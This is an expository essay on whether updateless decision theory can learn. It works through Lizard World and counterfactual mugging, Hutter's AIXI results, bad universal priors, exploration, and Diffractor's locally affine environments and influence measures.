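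Suppose utility is capped at the equivalent of $1 million, and the lizards watch a thousand worlds, each with the same prior weight as their own. If they split the reward evenly among the worlds, refusing on Earth earns $1,000, which is less than $4,950, so the agent pays Omega. If they give the whole million only for refusing everywhere, the agent refuses when Omega visits at most 202 of the worlds and pays when it visits more, because refusing costs $4,950 in each world Omega visits and nothing in the others. A bound on utility therefore protects the agent from all-or-nothing lizards only if muggings are common.

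The remaining defense is feedback, which can tell an updateful agent directly that it has overestimated the value of avoiding apples and train it to have more sensible expectations. Demski has in mind something like Bayesian reinforcement learning, or an agent that aims at its overseer's approval, with feedback only some of the time. Such feedback is just another observation made on Earth for a UDT agent there. Its policy may take the feedback into account, but the feedback doesn't change the prior weight of Lizard World or the reward for ignoring the advice.

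The remaining suggestion is that a reasonable prior would give these beings little weight from the start. The commenter considered this a matter for philosophy, which still has to work out what our priors should be, and doubted that it had much to do with learning. Demski agreed that the two were close. But a reasonable prior has to do more for UDT than for an updateful agent. If an updateful agent starts by giving the lizards too much weight, a week on Earth corrects the mistake. A UDT agent's prior has to be right about the lizards before the agent has seen anything, and also about the relative weights of Earth and every world whose rewards depend on what happens on Earth.

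### Worlds that reward the opposite

Another commenter challenged Demski's claim that UDT with a broad prior "will probably not learn", arguing that for every Lizard World that rewards an action, there may be an Anti-Lizard World that penalizes it. The lizards would then have a systematic effect only if the prior gave one kind of world more weight than the other.

Demski conceded that he had overstated the problem, but he still doubted that everything would cancel. He now claimed only that an agent whose broad prior wasn't designed with this concern in mind will probably face many situations in which other possibilities influence its actions more than its knowledge of its own branch does.

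Cancellation doesn't have to be perfect to help. Suppose Lizard World has a weight of 0.001, and a world of anti-lizards, who give the same reward to agents that would pay Omega, has a weight of 0.0009. Earth has the remaining 0.9981. The agent now refuses a single mugging only if

0.0001 × R > 0.9981 × $4,950,

that is, if the reward exceeds about $49 million. Without the anti-lizards, about $5 million was enough. They have made refusal ten times as expensive for the lizards, but they haven't ruled it out.

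A simplicity prior gives no reason to expect a much closer match. The programs for the two worlds may differ only in a single condition, but if one is just one bit longer, it has half the weight, and half the lizards' influence remains. To rescue a universal prior, a defender of the reply would have to show that in every late decision the remaining influence is smaller than what is at stake in the agent's own branch, with both weighted by the prior. This is especially hard when the stakes are low. If Omega plays for cents instead of dollars, one hundredth as much remaining influence is enough to change the decision.

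Demski's weaker claim does not rule out a prior designed to make these rewards cancel. One could pair every hypothesis with a mirror image of equal weight that rewards the opposite behavior, so that lizards and anti-lizards would cancel exactly. But the same rule pairs Omega with the coin-tossing No-mega of the new-coin game. Paying is then worth $2,450 and refusing $2,500, so the agent refuses a one-off mugging. With fresh coins, it could again learn whether it faced Omega or No-mega. The harder problem is defining the mirror image at all when the agent has thousands of possible actions instead of two.

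### Limited computing power

A third commenter thought the simplest way to ignore weird hypotheses was to appeal to computing power. Many other worlds are more probable than Lizard World and take less computation to think about, so an agent with limited resources gains more by thinking about those. If the lizards have similar limits, they probably won't use their resources on Earth, which makes them even less worth considering. If they have vastly more computing power, an agent on Earth can't analyze their world, so they gain nothing by trying to influence the agent.

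This is sensible advice for a person, but the lizards' offer is easy to analyze. It takes one sentence to state and one line of arithmetic to evaluate, however complicated the rest of their world is. The lizards don't have to simulate Earth either, because they only need to know what the agent would do when Omega asks for money.

The reply also changes the procedure. An agent that drops resource-intensive hypotheses is no longer maximizing expected utility under a universal prior, so its success wouldn't show that ordinary UDT can learn with such a prior. And if its resources grow, it may eventually be able to consider the hypotheses it dropped. The commenter more or less accepted this, writing that nobody needs to worry about lizard worlds until we have solved our problems on Earth and started turning galaxies into computers. But the learning criterion covers all late decisions, including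 those made after that point.

Anyone who defends the universal prior with this reply would need to show that the neglected hypotheses, taken together, would never have changed the decision. Failing that, they could defend a permanent limit on which hypotheses the agent considers, but they would then have to explain why the agent should keep the limit as it grows more capable. Another commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* asked whether agents using a computable approximation to Solomonoff's prior would want to "lock out" hypotheses that require a lot of computation. The commenter expected the answer to be "it depends", with arguments on both sides.

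### Muggers and anti-muggers

Long before Lizard World, people discussing Nesov's problem worried about an "anti-mugger" who, like No-mega, rewards those who would refuse. The LessWrong discussion *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* includes the answer that a real agent presumably has something like a universal prior, and pays the mugger because muggers are more likely to exist than anti-muggers.

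As with No-mega, the mugger must be about twice as likely as the anti-mugger before paying is the better policy. Another participant objected that other probabilities matter too. Suppose muggers are a hundred times as likely as anti-muggers and a million times as likely as lizards. Paying is still the worse policy if the lizards offer more than $4.85 billion. One would therefore have to compare all the hypotheses that reward paying with all those that reward refusing, weighting each by its prior probability and the size of its reward. The same participant doubted that anyone knows enough to say which policy UDT would choose under a given prior, and therefore doubted that UDT was useful.

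Someone replied in the same discussion that none of this matters to the thought experiment, which makes Omega trustworthy so that the agent will believe Omega and disregard other situations. If a universal prior happened to favor anti-muggers, they added, one could change the story. This is a fair defense of counterfactual mugging as a test of one feature of a decision theory, but it doesn't help an agent that has to find out for itself which situation it is in.

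The participant who had raised the doubt replied with a dilemma. The agent comes to believe Omega only after meeting it. If the agent updates on that meeting, why shouldn't it also update on the coin, and refuse? If it doesn't update, Omega's trustworthiness makes no difference, and the agent must do whatever was best under its original prior, which includes Lizard World.

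## Why a prior over every environment teaches nothing

A UDT agent struggles with Lizard World, a single hypothesis, because the agent never updates. A prior over every possible environment causes trouble even for an agent that updates on everything it sees, and even when environments respond only to the actions the agent actually takes. If environments can respond to its whole policy, the agent has far more to learn and less evidence to learn it from.

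### AIXI and Hutter's theorem

In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, an ideal agent that uses Solomonoff's prior to choose actions. AIXI weights programs for environments by that prior, discards those its observations have refuted, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but it serves as a standard for what a learner with unlimited computing power could do.

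Let w(ν) be the prior weight of environment ν, and let V(π, ν) be the average reward that policy π earns there, with rewards between 0 and 1. AIXI follows the policy

argmax over π of Σ w(ν) × V(π, ν), summed over all environments ν.

This is the UDT formula applied to ordinary environments. AIXI updates on its observations, but UDT and updating lead to the same actions when no branch depends on what the agent does in another. Results about AIXI therefore also apply to a UDT agent whose universal prior contains only environments without such dependence.

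For the same reason, AIXI meets Demski's learning criterion whatever its prior. If it learns badly, it fails the richness condition instead.

In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter (2002) calls a policy self-optimizing for a class of environments if its average reward in each one approaches the best that an agent who knew the environment could get. He proves that if a class has a self-optimizing policy, then the policy of a Bayesian agent whose prior gives every environment in the class some weight is self-optimizing too.

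The proof is short. Let d(ν) be the amount by which some policy's average reward in ν falls short of the best possible, and let D(ν) be the same shortfall for the Bayesian agent. The Bayesian agent maximizes the weighted average reward, so no policy has a smaller weighted shortfall:

Σ w(ν) × D(ν) ≤ Σ w(ν) × d(ν).

No shortfall is negative, so the term for the true environment μ cannot exceed the whole sum on the left. Therefore

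D(μ) ≤ (1 / w(μ)) × Σ w(ν) × d(ν).

If the other policy is self-optimizing, every d(ν) shrinks to zero as the agent's lifetime grows, and so does D(μ). A small prior weight only delays this. If w(μ) is 2⁻²⁰, for example, the bound is useless until the other policy's average shortfall drops below about one in a million.

These steps involve no updating, and they don't require environments to be unaffected by what the agent does in other branches. They work just as well for a UDT agent with a prior over policy-dependent environments, provided that some policy does well in all of them.

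Hutter's main example of a class with such a policy is the ergodic Markov decision processes. In these environments, the next observation depends only on the current one and the latest action, and some policy keeps revisiting every state, so no mistake is permanent. An agent that acts for m steps can act at random for about m^(2/3) of them, estimate how the environment works, and then act on its estimates. With a million steps, it explores for about 10,000, and its average shortfall is on the order of 1 percent. But the agent must care enough about the distant future. With geometric discounting, like the weekly factor of 0.999 in the Lizard World example, even this class has no self-optimizing policy.

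The theorem also depends on the agent averaging over models of the environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) studies an agent called AIQI, which learns how much reward to expect without building such models. AIQI can fail to approach the best value even in a class of one environment, where always taking the right action is trivially self-optimizing.

### Heaven and hell

Hutter's 2000 paper already gave a class of environments for which no policy is self-optimizing. The class has two environments, μ₀ and μ₁, and the agent has two actions, 0 and 1. In μ₀, an agent whose first action is 0 gets a reward of 1 at every step (heaven), and an agent whose first action is 1 never gets any reward (hell). In μ₁, these outcomes are swapped. Later actions make no difference in either environment.

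An agent that knows whether it is in μ₀ or μ₁ can always reach heaven, but one that doesn't know must guess. If it chooses action 1 with probability p, its expected average reward is p in μ₁ and 1 − p in μ₀. The best possible average is 1, so the agent falls short by 1 − p in μ₁ and by p in μ₀. At least one of these shortfalls is one half or more, however long the agent lives.

A Bayesian agent that gives μ₁ a weight of 0.51 chooses action 1. If it is in μ₀, updating on its first reward makes it certain of this, but by then the knowledge is useless.

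Both environments have very short programs, so every universal prior contains them. Therefore, no policy is self-optimizing for the class of all computable environments, and Hutter's theorem gives AIXI no guarantee there.

Hutter considered a more lenient standard, which counts wrong decisions instead of lost reward. Under this standard, choosing hell is a single mistake, made with too little information, because all actions in hell earn the same reward. Demski's criterion is lenient in the same way, since every decision from the second step on is optimal under P₀, P₁ and all later priors. An agent can therefore satisfy the criterion and still end up in hell permanently, so the question also needs the richness condition.

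### Priors that lock AIXI into a policy

A universal prior depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. This choice hardly matters for an agent that only predicts, since changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of errors. But Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that when an agent also acts, the choice can determine almost everything the agent does.

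Their main construction is the dogmatic prior. Take any computable policy π and any universal prior, and let ξ be the weighted mixture of environments under that prior. Now define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. Mix the two:

ξ′ = ½ × ν + (ε / 2) × ξ, where ε is a small positive number.

The new mixture contains ξ, so it still gives positive weight to every environment and counts as universal. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same observations. No evidence can shift weight between them, and they stay in the ratio 1 to ε. A departure from π earns nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its expected value is at most

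ε / (1 + ε), which is less than ε.

The agent therefore keeps following π as long as it expects π to earn more than ε.

For example, suppose that ε is 0.01 and that π is to pull the left lever of a slot machine forever. The left lever pays 0.3 on average, and the right lever pays 0.9. The agent believes that trying the right lever is worth less than 0.01, so it never learns that the right lever pays more. In Leike and Hutter's example, an agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. The prior can lock it into a policy that gets only every third bit right, although guessing at random would get half right.

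This is a formal version of the god who forbids apples. No observation can refute the threat unless the agent disobeys.

The other construction, the indifference prior, applies to an agent that cares only about its first m steps. The prior is built from a machine that scrambles the agent's first m actions with a random string of m bits. Under this prior, the agent's actions don't affect what it expects to receive, so every policy is optimal.

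Requiring the machine behind the prior and some standard machine to imitate each other using short programs excludes very little if π is as simple as "do nothing". With ε at 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to imitate the standard one. The standard machine can imitate the dogmatic one with a program about as long as a description of the standard machine, ε and π. Leike and Hutter regard these dogmatic machines as unnatural, but the best attempt they know of to define a natural machine failed.

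Their constructions show that bad universal priors exist, not that a prior based on an everyday programming language is one of them. But a milder failure is unavoidable. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) reports a proof by Laurent Orseau that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior comes to act optimally, even on average over time, in every computable environment. The agent eventually stops exploring, and some environments contain a reward that it could find only by exploring further.

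### What exploration can repair

Researchers responded by changing the agent. Lattimore and Hutter defined two goals. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a class, the value of its policy from its current position approaches the best value still available from there. Weak asymptotic optimality requires this only on average over time, so the agent can keep exploring occasionally forever.

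"Asymptotically Optimal Agents" proves that, for any computable discount function, no deterministic agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. In one environment, "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives nothing. After some time T, a strongly optimal agent must never again choose "down" for a long stretch. A second environment is identical except that a long enough stretch of "down" after T unlocks a reward of 1 forever. The agent sees the same things in both environments, so it acts the same way and never unlocks the reward.

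This proof does not apply to agents that explore at random. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at time t, for example, explores less and less but never stops. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) built a randomly exploring agent, Inq, that is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. Its prior leaves only a finite amount of information to gain, so its exploration fades. Provided that it does not plan ever further ahead, its value converges to the best available in every computable environment, a goal that Leike and Hutter had listed as impossible four years earlier.

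*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends Thompson sampling as a simpler remedy for AIXI's bad priors. The agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then picks again. This achieves the weak version of the goal.

Exploration can do permanent harm in a world with traps. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) assume that no course of action brings nearly maximal reward forever. They prove that a strongly optimal agent then makes every conceivable event either happen or become permanently impossible. Since the agent's own destruction is one such event, the agent will, with probability 1, either destroy itself or become permanently unable to. It still counts as optimal, because the definition compares it only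 with the best that is still achievable from its current situation. But if the environment lets agents recover from mistakes, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that, under mild conditions on discounting, asymptotic optimality also keeps the agent's total losses growing more slowly than time.

None of these agents resolves Demski's question. Inq and the Thompson sampler sometimes take actions they expect to be worse than the alternatives, whereas a UDT agent must follow the policy that is best under its prior. It will explore if its prior makes exploration worthwhile, but adding exploration any other way would change the decision rule.

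### Counting policy-dependent environments

Alex Appel, who writes as Diffractor, has tried most directly to explain why UDT has been so hard to turn into a learning algorithm. He considers an agent that lives for a fixed number of steps, with finitely many possible actions and observations. A policy must specify an action for every string of observations the agent might have seen before its last observation.

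With two actions, two observations and three steps, there are 7 decision points, one for each observation string: the empty string, two strings of length one and four of length two. This gives 2⁷ = 128 policies. With ten steps there are 1,023 decision points and 2¹⁰²³ policies, a number with 308 digits. The last two columns of the table give the number of probabilities needed to fully describe one environment of each kind.

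| Steps | Decision points | Policies | Ordinary environment | Policy-dependent environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 128 | 42 | 896 |
| 5 | 31 | about 2.1 billion | 682 | about 67 billion |
| 10 | 1,023 | 2¹⁰²³ | 699,050 | 1,023 × 2¹⁰²³ |

Specifying an ordinary environment takes one probability for each history of actions and observations. A policy-dependent environment takes one for each observation string under each policy, because changing any one action in the policy may change all the probabilities. Computing UDT 1.1 in the obvious way also requires comparing all the policies.

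UDT cannot learn under this prior because the environments are too varied; the number of policies only makes it slow. For any policy π, the class contains an environment e(π) that gives a good outcome to an agent with exactly that policy and a terrible outcome to every other agent. In the ten-step case, for example, the first nine observations can be fair coin flips, independent of the agent. The last observation is 1 if the agent's policy matches π at all 1,023 decision points and 0 otherwise, and the agent's utility equals that observation.

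The agent makes only ten decisions. The other 1,013 belong to histories that never happen, yet the agent loses everything if any of them differs from the favored policy π. The coin flips have the same probabilities whichever policy is favored, so they provide no information about π. The agent's only informative observation comes after its last decision.

Each policy succeeds in exactly one of these environments. Choosing a policy at random doesn't help, because the chances of success in the different environments then add up to 1. With three steps, the agent's chance of success in some environment is at most 1/128, and with ten steps, at most 1 in 2¹⁰²³. No policy does well across the class, so Hutter's theorem gives no guarantee here.

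Leike and Hutter used a milder version of the same device for ordinary environments. Their "buddy environments" lead the agent to one history and then reward it forever if it acts as a chosen policy would, and never if it doesn't. They used these environments to show that no policy does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some. But a buddy environment tests only a decision that the agent actually reaches. Lizard World is closer to e(π), since the lizards reward an agent in one world for decisions it would make in another.

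Repeating the game helps only if the environment scores each round separately. The agent could then try one policy after another, much as in an early example of Hutter's where one of N outputs is correct and the agent may fail N − 1 times before finding it. For three steps that means up to 127 failures, but for ten steps the search would never end in practice. If the environment instead scores the policy the agent follows over its entire life, the rounds together form one longer game, and the agent cannot try again.

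### The connection to no-free-lunch theorems

No-free-lunch theorems in learning theory show that if all functions are equally likely, no method of predicting an unknown function from examples does better than any other on unseen cases.

An agent is trying to learn which strings of ten bits have a certain property. There are 1,024 strings, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible properties. If the agent starts out treating these as equally likely, then after it has seen the answers for 1,000 strings, all 2²⁴ ways of filling in the other 24 answers are still equally likely, and it can only guess. If the agent knows instead that the property is the value of one of the ten bits, there are only ten candidates, and four well-chosen examples are enough to identify the right one.

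Diffractor argues that research on UDT has run into the same obstacle without recognizing it, and that policy-dependent environments are even worse than arbitrary functions. An agent that sees a function's answer for one string has at least learned that answer permanently, while an agent that goes through one of the e(π) environments learns only whether the policy it followed was the right one.

With equal weight on all the e(π), every policy has the same expected utility, so UDT has no basis for preferring any of them. A universal prior weights them unequally, so a defender of simplicity could object that the theorem does not apply to it. Such a prior gives almost no weight to the e(π) for a typical ten-step policy, which takes about 1,023 bits to describe, and much more to the e(π) for "always choose action 0", which has a very short program.

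The objection is right that the tie disappears, but the agent has only guessed the policy with the most prior weight, without learning which policy the environment favors. A preference for short programs also does not by itself concentrate the prior on environments an agent can learn, because the cases that cause trouble (heaven and hell, the one-coin mugging and Lizard World) all have short descriptions.

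### Choosing the class

Learning theorists choose a class of environments and look for a method that does well in every one of them. The class must be broad enough to contain the environment the agent is likely to face, but narrow enough that learning is possible. Diffractor thinks work on UDT should also start by choosing such a class. He predicts that Bayesians will either never find a prior with good learning properties over policy-dependent problems, or find one that works because it puts much of its weight on a far smaller class whose structure an agent can exploit.

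Diffractor presents this as an informed prediction, not a theorem. He also allows that the smaller class might be learnable only in a sense close to the strict technical one.

Part of the claim is easy to prove if "good learning properties" means a small expected shortfall. Suppose utility runs from 0 to 1, and a UDT agent's average utility, weighted by its prior, is within 0.01 of what it could get if it knew its environment. Then environments where it falls short by more than 0.1 have a total weight of at most 0.1, since otherwise they alone would push the average shortfall above 0.01. So at least 90 percent of the prior lies on environments where a single policy comes within 0.1 of the best possible utility. Conversely, Hutter's inequality implies that if one policy does well throughout a class, a UDT agent with a prior over that class will also do well in each of its environments, given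 enough time.

Some readers object that an agent must be updating if it works out what kind of environment it is in. Diffractor replies that UDT 1.1 already relies on an enormous amount of information about its environment, and that this information is hidden in the prior in the usual problem descriptions, such as the textbook version of counterfactual mugging.

Even a small shortfall fails Demski's criterion. A class containing only the one-coin mugging is trivially learnable in Hutter's sense, because always paying has the highest expected value from the start. But it violates the criterion when the coin lands tails, as does any prior that gives the mugging even a tiny weight with nothing to offset it. Putting most of the prior on a good class, such as Diffractor's candidate, which limits how much situations can affect one another, would therefore not be enough to meet the criterion in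 every branch. The remaining weight would also have to be zero or balanced by other hypotheses.

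## Limiting how much one situation can depend on another

Diffractor's *UDT1.01* (2024), a series of posts about running UDT on limited computing power, is the most developed attempt so far to find environments in which something like UDT can learn. It concentrates on environments where the effect of an action in one situation doesn't depend on what the agent does in the others. In such environments, one can measure how strongly each decision affects events elsewhere and ask whether an agent ever abandons commitments that looked good at the start.

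### Locally affine environments

A situation is a history of observations after which the agent has to act. The agent may randomize, so its policy π gives a probability for each action in each situation. For a policy-dependent environment e, let e(h, π) be the probabilities of the next observation after situation h.

The environment is locally affine if, for every h, e(h, π) is an affine function of π, meaning a linear function plus a constant. To see what this requires, blend two policies π and ρ by giving π's action probabilities a weight of λ and ρ's a weight of 1 − λ in every situation. The probabilities of the next observation must blend in the same proportions:

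e(h, λπ + (1 − λ)ρ) = λ × e(h, π) + (1 − λ) × e(h, ρ).

Shifting the action probabilities in one situation then has the same effect on what follows h whatever the agent does everywhere else.

Counterfactual mugging meets this definition, because after heads the chance that $10,000 arrives equals the agent's chance of paying on tails. The game with the red and green buttons doesn't meet it, because the chance of winning $10 is the chance of pressing green in one round multiplied by the chance in the other, so the effect of one press depends on the other. Ordinary environments meet the definition as long as each observation records the agent's latest action, since the next observation then depends only on the recorded history and the agent's current action.

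In a strong locally affine environment, e(h, π) must be a probability distribution for every policy. The plain version requires only that the values add up to 1, so some may be negative or greater than 1. Diffractor allows this because it lets him approximate almost any policy-dependent environment. He picks a default policy and replaces e with its tangent there, much as a tangent line approximates a curve. The result is accurate for policies close to the default, but for a policy far from it, an observation may get a "probability" of −0.4.

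Locally affine environments also have much shorter descriptions. Diffractor estimates that, with A actions, O observations and n steps, the count of numbers needed falls from about A^(Oⁿ) × Oⁿ⁺¹ to about A × O²ⁿ⁺¹. With two actions and two observations, each situation needs one constant, plus one number per decision point.

| Steps | Ordinary environment | Locally affine environment | Any policy-dependent environment |
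|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42 | 56 | 896 |
| 5 | 682 | 992 | about 67 billion |
| 10 | 699,050 | 1,047,552 | 1,023 × 2¹⁰²³ |

### Influence measures

Keep to two actions and two observations, and call each pair 0 and 1. Let π(x) be the chance that the agent takes action 1 in situation x. In a locally affine environment, the probability that observation 1 follows situation y has the form

c(y) + Σ s(x → y) × π(x), summed over all situations x.

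The constant c(y) is the probability of observation 1 after y when the agent always takes action 0. The number s(x → y) is the signed influence of x on y. Taking action 1 at x makes observation 1 more likely after y if s(x → y) is positive and less likely if it is negative. The absolute value of s(x → y) is written m(x → y), and these values for all x make up the influence measure of y. If m(x → y) is 0.03, switching the action at x changes the probabilities after y by three percentage points.

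In counterfactual mugging, let x be the situation after tails, where action 1 is paying, and y the situation after heads, where observation 1 is receiving the money. Omega makes the probability of observation 1 equal to π(x), so the signed influence is +1. The coin-tossing No-mega makes this probability 1 − π(x), so the signed influence is −1. An Omega that predicts correctly 90 percent of the time makes this probability 0.1 + 0.8 × π(x), so the signed influence is 0.8.

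In a strong locally affine environment, the total influence on any one situation is at most 1. Suppose the agent takes action 1 wherever its signed influence on y is positive, and action 0 elsewhere. The probability of observation 1 after y is then c(y) plus all the positive influences, which cannot exceed 1. Under the reverse policy it is c(y) minus the sizes of all the negative influences, which cannot be less than 0. Subtracting the second quantity from the first gives

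Σ m(x → y) ≤ 1, summed over all situations x.

### Outgrowing early commitments

Diffractor developed this framework to find out whether a UDT agent is stuck forever with its poor initial judgment. Let μ(x) be the probability that the agent reaches situation x under some baseline policy, let m(x → y) be the influence of x on y, and let utility run from 0 to 1. An action at x can change expected utility through what follows y by at most μ(y) × m(x → y), because changing what happens in an improbable situation has little effect on expected utility. The agent always passes through the start of time, before any observation, so μ(y) = 1 when y is the start, and the limit is the influence of x on the start. The action can change expected utility through the agent's own future after x by at most μ(x).

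This gives Diffractor's rule of thumb. If μ(x) is well above the influence of x on the start of time, the agent's decision at x is mostly about making x go well. If the influence is larger, the decision mostly serves the agent's original plans. Even a small influence can easily be larger than μ(x). After ten fair coin flips, the agent is in a situation with a probability of about 0.001, and an influence of 0.03 on the start is about thirty times as large.

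To outgrow an early commitment, the agent must reach situations where this ratio is small nearly all the time. Let h be an infinite history and hᵢ its first i observations. Diffractor's limit condition says that for every h and every situation y,

(1/n) × Σ m(hᵢ → y) / μ(hᵢ), summed from i = 0 to n, tends to 0 as n grows.

An agent that meets this condition may still sometimes defer to an early version of itself, but the share of decisions in which it does so approaches zero. Diffractor presents the condition as something one would like to prove about a proposed version of UDT. He also suggests variants, such as requiring it only with probability 1, or requiring the average to shrink at some minimum rate.

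If the history is drawn from μ, strong local affineness guarantees the variant with probability 1. A random history passes through x with probability μ(x), so x adds μ(x) × m(x → y) / μ(x) = m(x → y) to the expected sum of the ratios. The expected sum over the whole history is therefore at most 1, so an agent can expect to meet at most one situation in its life whose influence on the start of time is as large as the situation's own probability. The sum is also finite with probability 1, so the average of the ratios tends to 0.

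The guarantee is stronger than necessary in one way, since the frequency of deferring could fall to zero even if the total influence were infinite. It also doesn't cover histories that the agent considered extremely improbable, where the frequency may stay high forever.

Diffractor calls this UDT's equivalent of a no-traps assumption. His example of a trap is an environment that rewards a single policy and punishes all others. An agent with such a hypothesis in its prior may follow the rewarded policy for its whole life, because no evidence stops it from thinking that its behavior affects what happened at the start.

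Strong local affineness excludes this environment. In the ten-step version, the chance of success is a product of 1,023 factors, one for each decision point. Near the favored policy, a small chance of deviating at any one point lowers the chance of success by the same amount, so each point has an influence of 1 and the total is 1,023. If the agent is certain to deviate at two points, the tangent at the favored policy puts the probability of success at −1. An environment that tested all 1,023 decisions equally would belong to the strong class only if each decision could change the chance of success by at most 1/1,023.

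Strong locally affine environments can still contain ordinary traps. In the heaven and hell environment, the agent's first action settles its rewards forever. This is an ordinary environment, so it is strong locally affine once observations record actions. The class therefore still has no self-optimizing policy, and a learning theorem for UDT would also need the usual kind of no-traps assumption.

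### Lizards with a limited budget

In one version of the fixed-policy trap, lizards reward the agent only if it would refuse every mugging on Earth. The probability that they reward it is the product of its probabilities of refusing each mugging, so when its policy is close to always refusing, each mugging has an influence of 1 on what happens in Lizard World. If the muggings never stop, the total influence is infinite.

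However, the tangent depends on the default policy. If an agent expects to pay Omega every week, a single refusal would earn it nothing from these lizards, so that refusal has zero influence. An approximation around that default therefore omits the lizards' rewards.

Suppose that the lizards' reward is linear in the agent's behavior. The agent's first observation reveals whether it is on Earth or in Lizard World, with even odds. On Earth, Omega comes every week with a new coin. The lizards offer a $1 million prize, and refusing in week k raises the agent's chance of winning it by 1/(k(k + 1)), averaged over all runs of earlier flips. These increments (1/2, 1/6, 1/12, ...) add up to 1, so the environment is strong locally affine.

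Without discounting, refusing in week k costs $4,950 on Earth and gains $1,000,000 / (k(k + 1)) in Lizard World, and the two worlds have the same prior probability. The agent therefore refuses while k(k + 1) is below about 202, which is through week 13. From week 14 it pays Omega, although it has never updated on being on Earth. A larger finite prize would only delay this, because the gain from refusing in a given week would still eventually fall below $4,950.

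The lizards can still control what the agent does on one improbable history by putting all their rewards there. Suppose the same increments reward refusing in week k only after an unbroken run of tails. The probability of that run halves every week, so the expected loss from refusing after it halves too, while the lizards' reward for refusing falls only about as fast as 1/k². The agent therefore refuses forever if tails keeps coming up, and starts paying once it has seen heads. The all-tails history is the gap in the guarantee, and it matters only if the learning criterion must hold on every history.

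Discounting can also restore the lizards' influence over the agent. If the agent discounts money on Earth by a factor of 0.999 a week and the lizards keep their original increments, the agent pays Omega from week 14 until around week 13,700 and then refuses forever, because by then so little remains at stake on Earth. The comparison of μ(x) with m(x → y) misses this because it assumes that the present situation could matter about as much as the situations it influences.

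### One coin passes the test

The one-coin mugging is strong locally affine too. Let xₜ be the agent's situation in week t after tails, which has probability ½ for every t. xₜ has an influence of 1 on whether the money arrives in week t after heads and no influence on what happens after heads in any other week.

Diffractor's limit condition holds for each of the situations that xₜ influences. For example, the agent's decisions affect the week 5 payout only in week 5, so the sum of the ratios is 1 / ½ = 2 from then on, and that sum divided by n goes to 0 as n grows. The same is true of every other payout. Yet UDT pays $100 every week, because once it can no longer influence one payout, there is a new one it can influence.

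The limit condition therefore protects the agent from any single situation in another branch, but not from infinitely many of them. Diffractor points out that one should add up all the influence measures, giving less weight to those of improbable situations, and calls the result "kind of a huge mess". For the learning criterion, one can sort the terms of this sum by when each situation split off from the agent's own history.

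### Adding up the influence

The following condition is not in Diffractor's posts but can be derived from his definitions. Fix a number s, and let hₛ be the agent's actual first s observations. To make P₀ and Pₛ agree on late decisions, these decisions must have little effect on the possibilities that don't continue hₛ. The condition is that for every s,

(1/μ(hₜ)) × Σ μ(y) × m(hₜ → y) tends to 0 as t grows,

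where the sum covers every situation y that does not continue hₛ. These are the situations in branches that split off within the first s observations, and also the agent's own situations before time s, because influence there changes which branch occurs.

Changing the action at hₜ affects futures that continue hₛ, which count under both priors, and other futures, which count only under P₀. If utility runs from 0 to 1, the effects on other futures change expected utility by at most the sum in the formula. Suppose one action at hₜ is better than the other under Pₛ, and choosing it adds at least g × μ(hₜ) to expected utility through the futures that continue hₛ. Once the expression in the formula is below g, the effects on other futures are too small to reverse the choice, so the best policy under P₀ takes the same action as the best policy under Pₛ. If this holds for every s, the agent meets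 the learning criterion on that history.

This argument needs three assumptions. The margin must exist whatever the agent does in other situations, since otherwise changing the policy in several situations at once could be better than any single change. The formula must tend to 0 for every policy the agent might choose, because μ depends on the policy. And g must not shrink toward zero, which is a strong assumption for an agent that lives forever and has bounded utility. If g does shrink, the influence must shrink faster.

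The argument also treats the whole prior as one locally affine environment, but a mixture of locally affine environments is not always locally affine. If the policy affects how likely the early observations are under each hypothesis, it also affects the weights of the hypotheses after those observations. Bayes' rule puts those effects in a denominator, which can make the dependence on the policy non-affine. The mixtures of muggings and lizards above avoid this problem because the observation that distinguishes the hypotheses has a fixed probability.

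With fresh coins, the agent's action after tails in week t affects only the situation with the same earlier flips and heads in week t. When t > s, that situation continues hₛ, so the sum is zero and the condition holds. This matches the earlier result that UDT agrees with Pₙ from week n + 1 on.

With one coin, all the situations that the agent influences split off at the first toss. In week t they have a total probability of ½, and the agent's own situation also has a probability of ½. For s = 1 the formula therefore gives

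(½ × 1) / ½ = 1

in every week, and the condition fails.

The condition also fails for the Omega that tosses new coins but pays according to the agent's chance of paying averaged over all runs of earlier flips. Each run counts for a tiny share of that average, but its probability is equally tiny. The formula gives 1 − 2⁻ˢ in every week after s. For s = 1 this is one half, although UDT and P₁ agree in that game under the usual stakes. The condition is therefore sufficient for agreement but not necessary. It does not account for how much money depends on each influence or in which direction.

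Cross-branch entanglement can last a long time without violating the condition. Suppose Omega reuses its coin but has a 1 percent chance of replacing it each week, and tells the agent whenever it does. A coin lasts a hundred weeks on average. According to P₀, the agent should always pay. According to Pₙ, it should refuse while Omega still uses a coin that the agent has updated on, and pay from the next coin onward. Omega eventually replaces every coin with probability 1, so the learning criterion holds with probability 1, even though there is no fixed limit on how many weeks a coin can matter.

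This is a small positive result about which muggings a learnable class can contain. It does not extend to a prior that also gives some weight to a coin Omega never replaces, unless another hypothesis offsets that weight.

### Whether reality has to cooperate

In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski suggests that one could keep UDT and still make an agent learn by restricting the entanglements its prior allows. This approach needs a bounded-entanglement assumption, which rules out worlds where one branch keeps depending on another forever.

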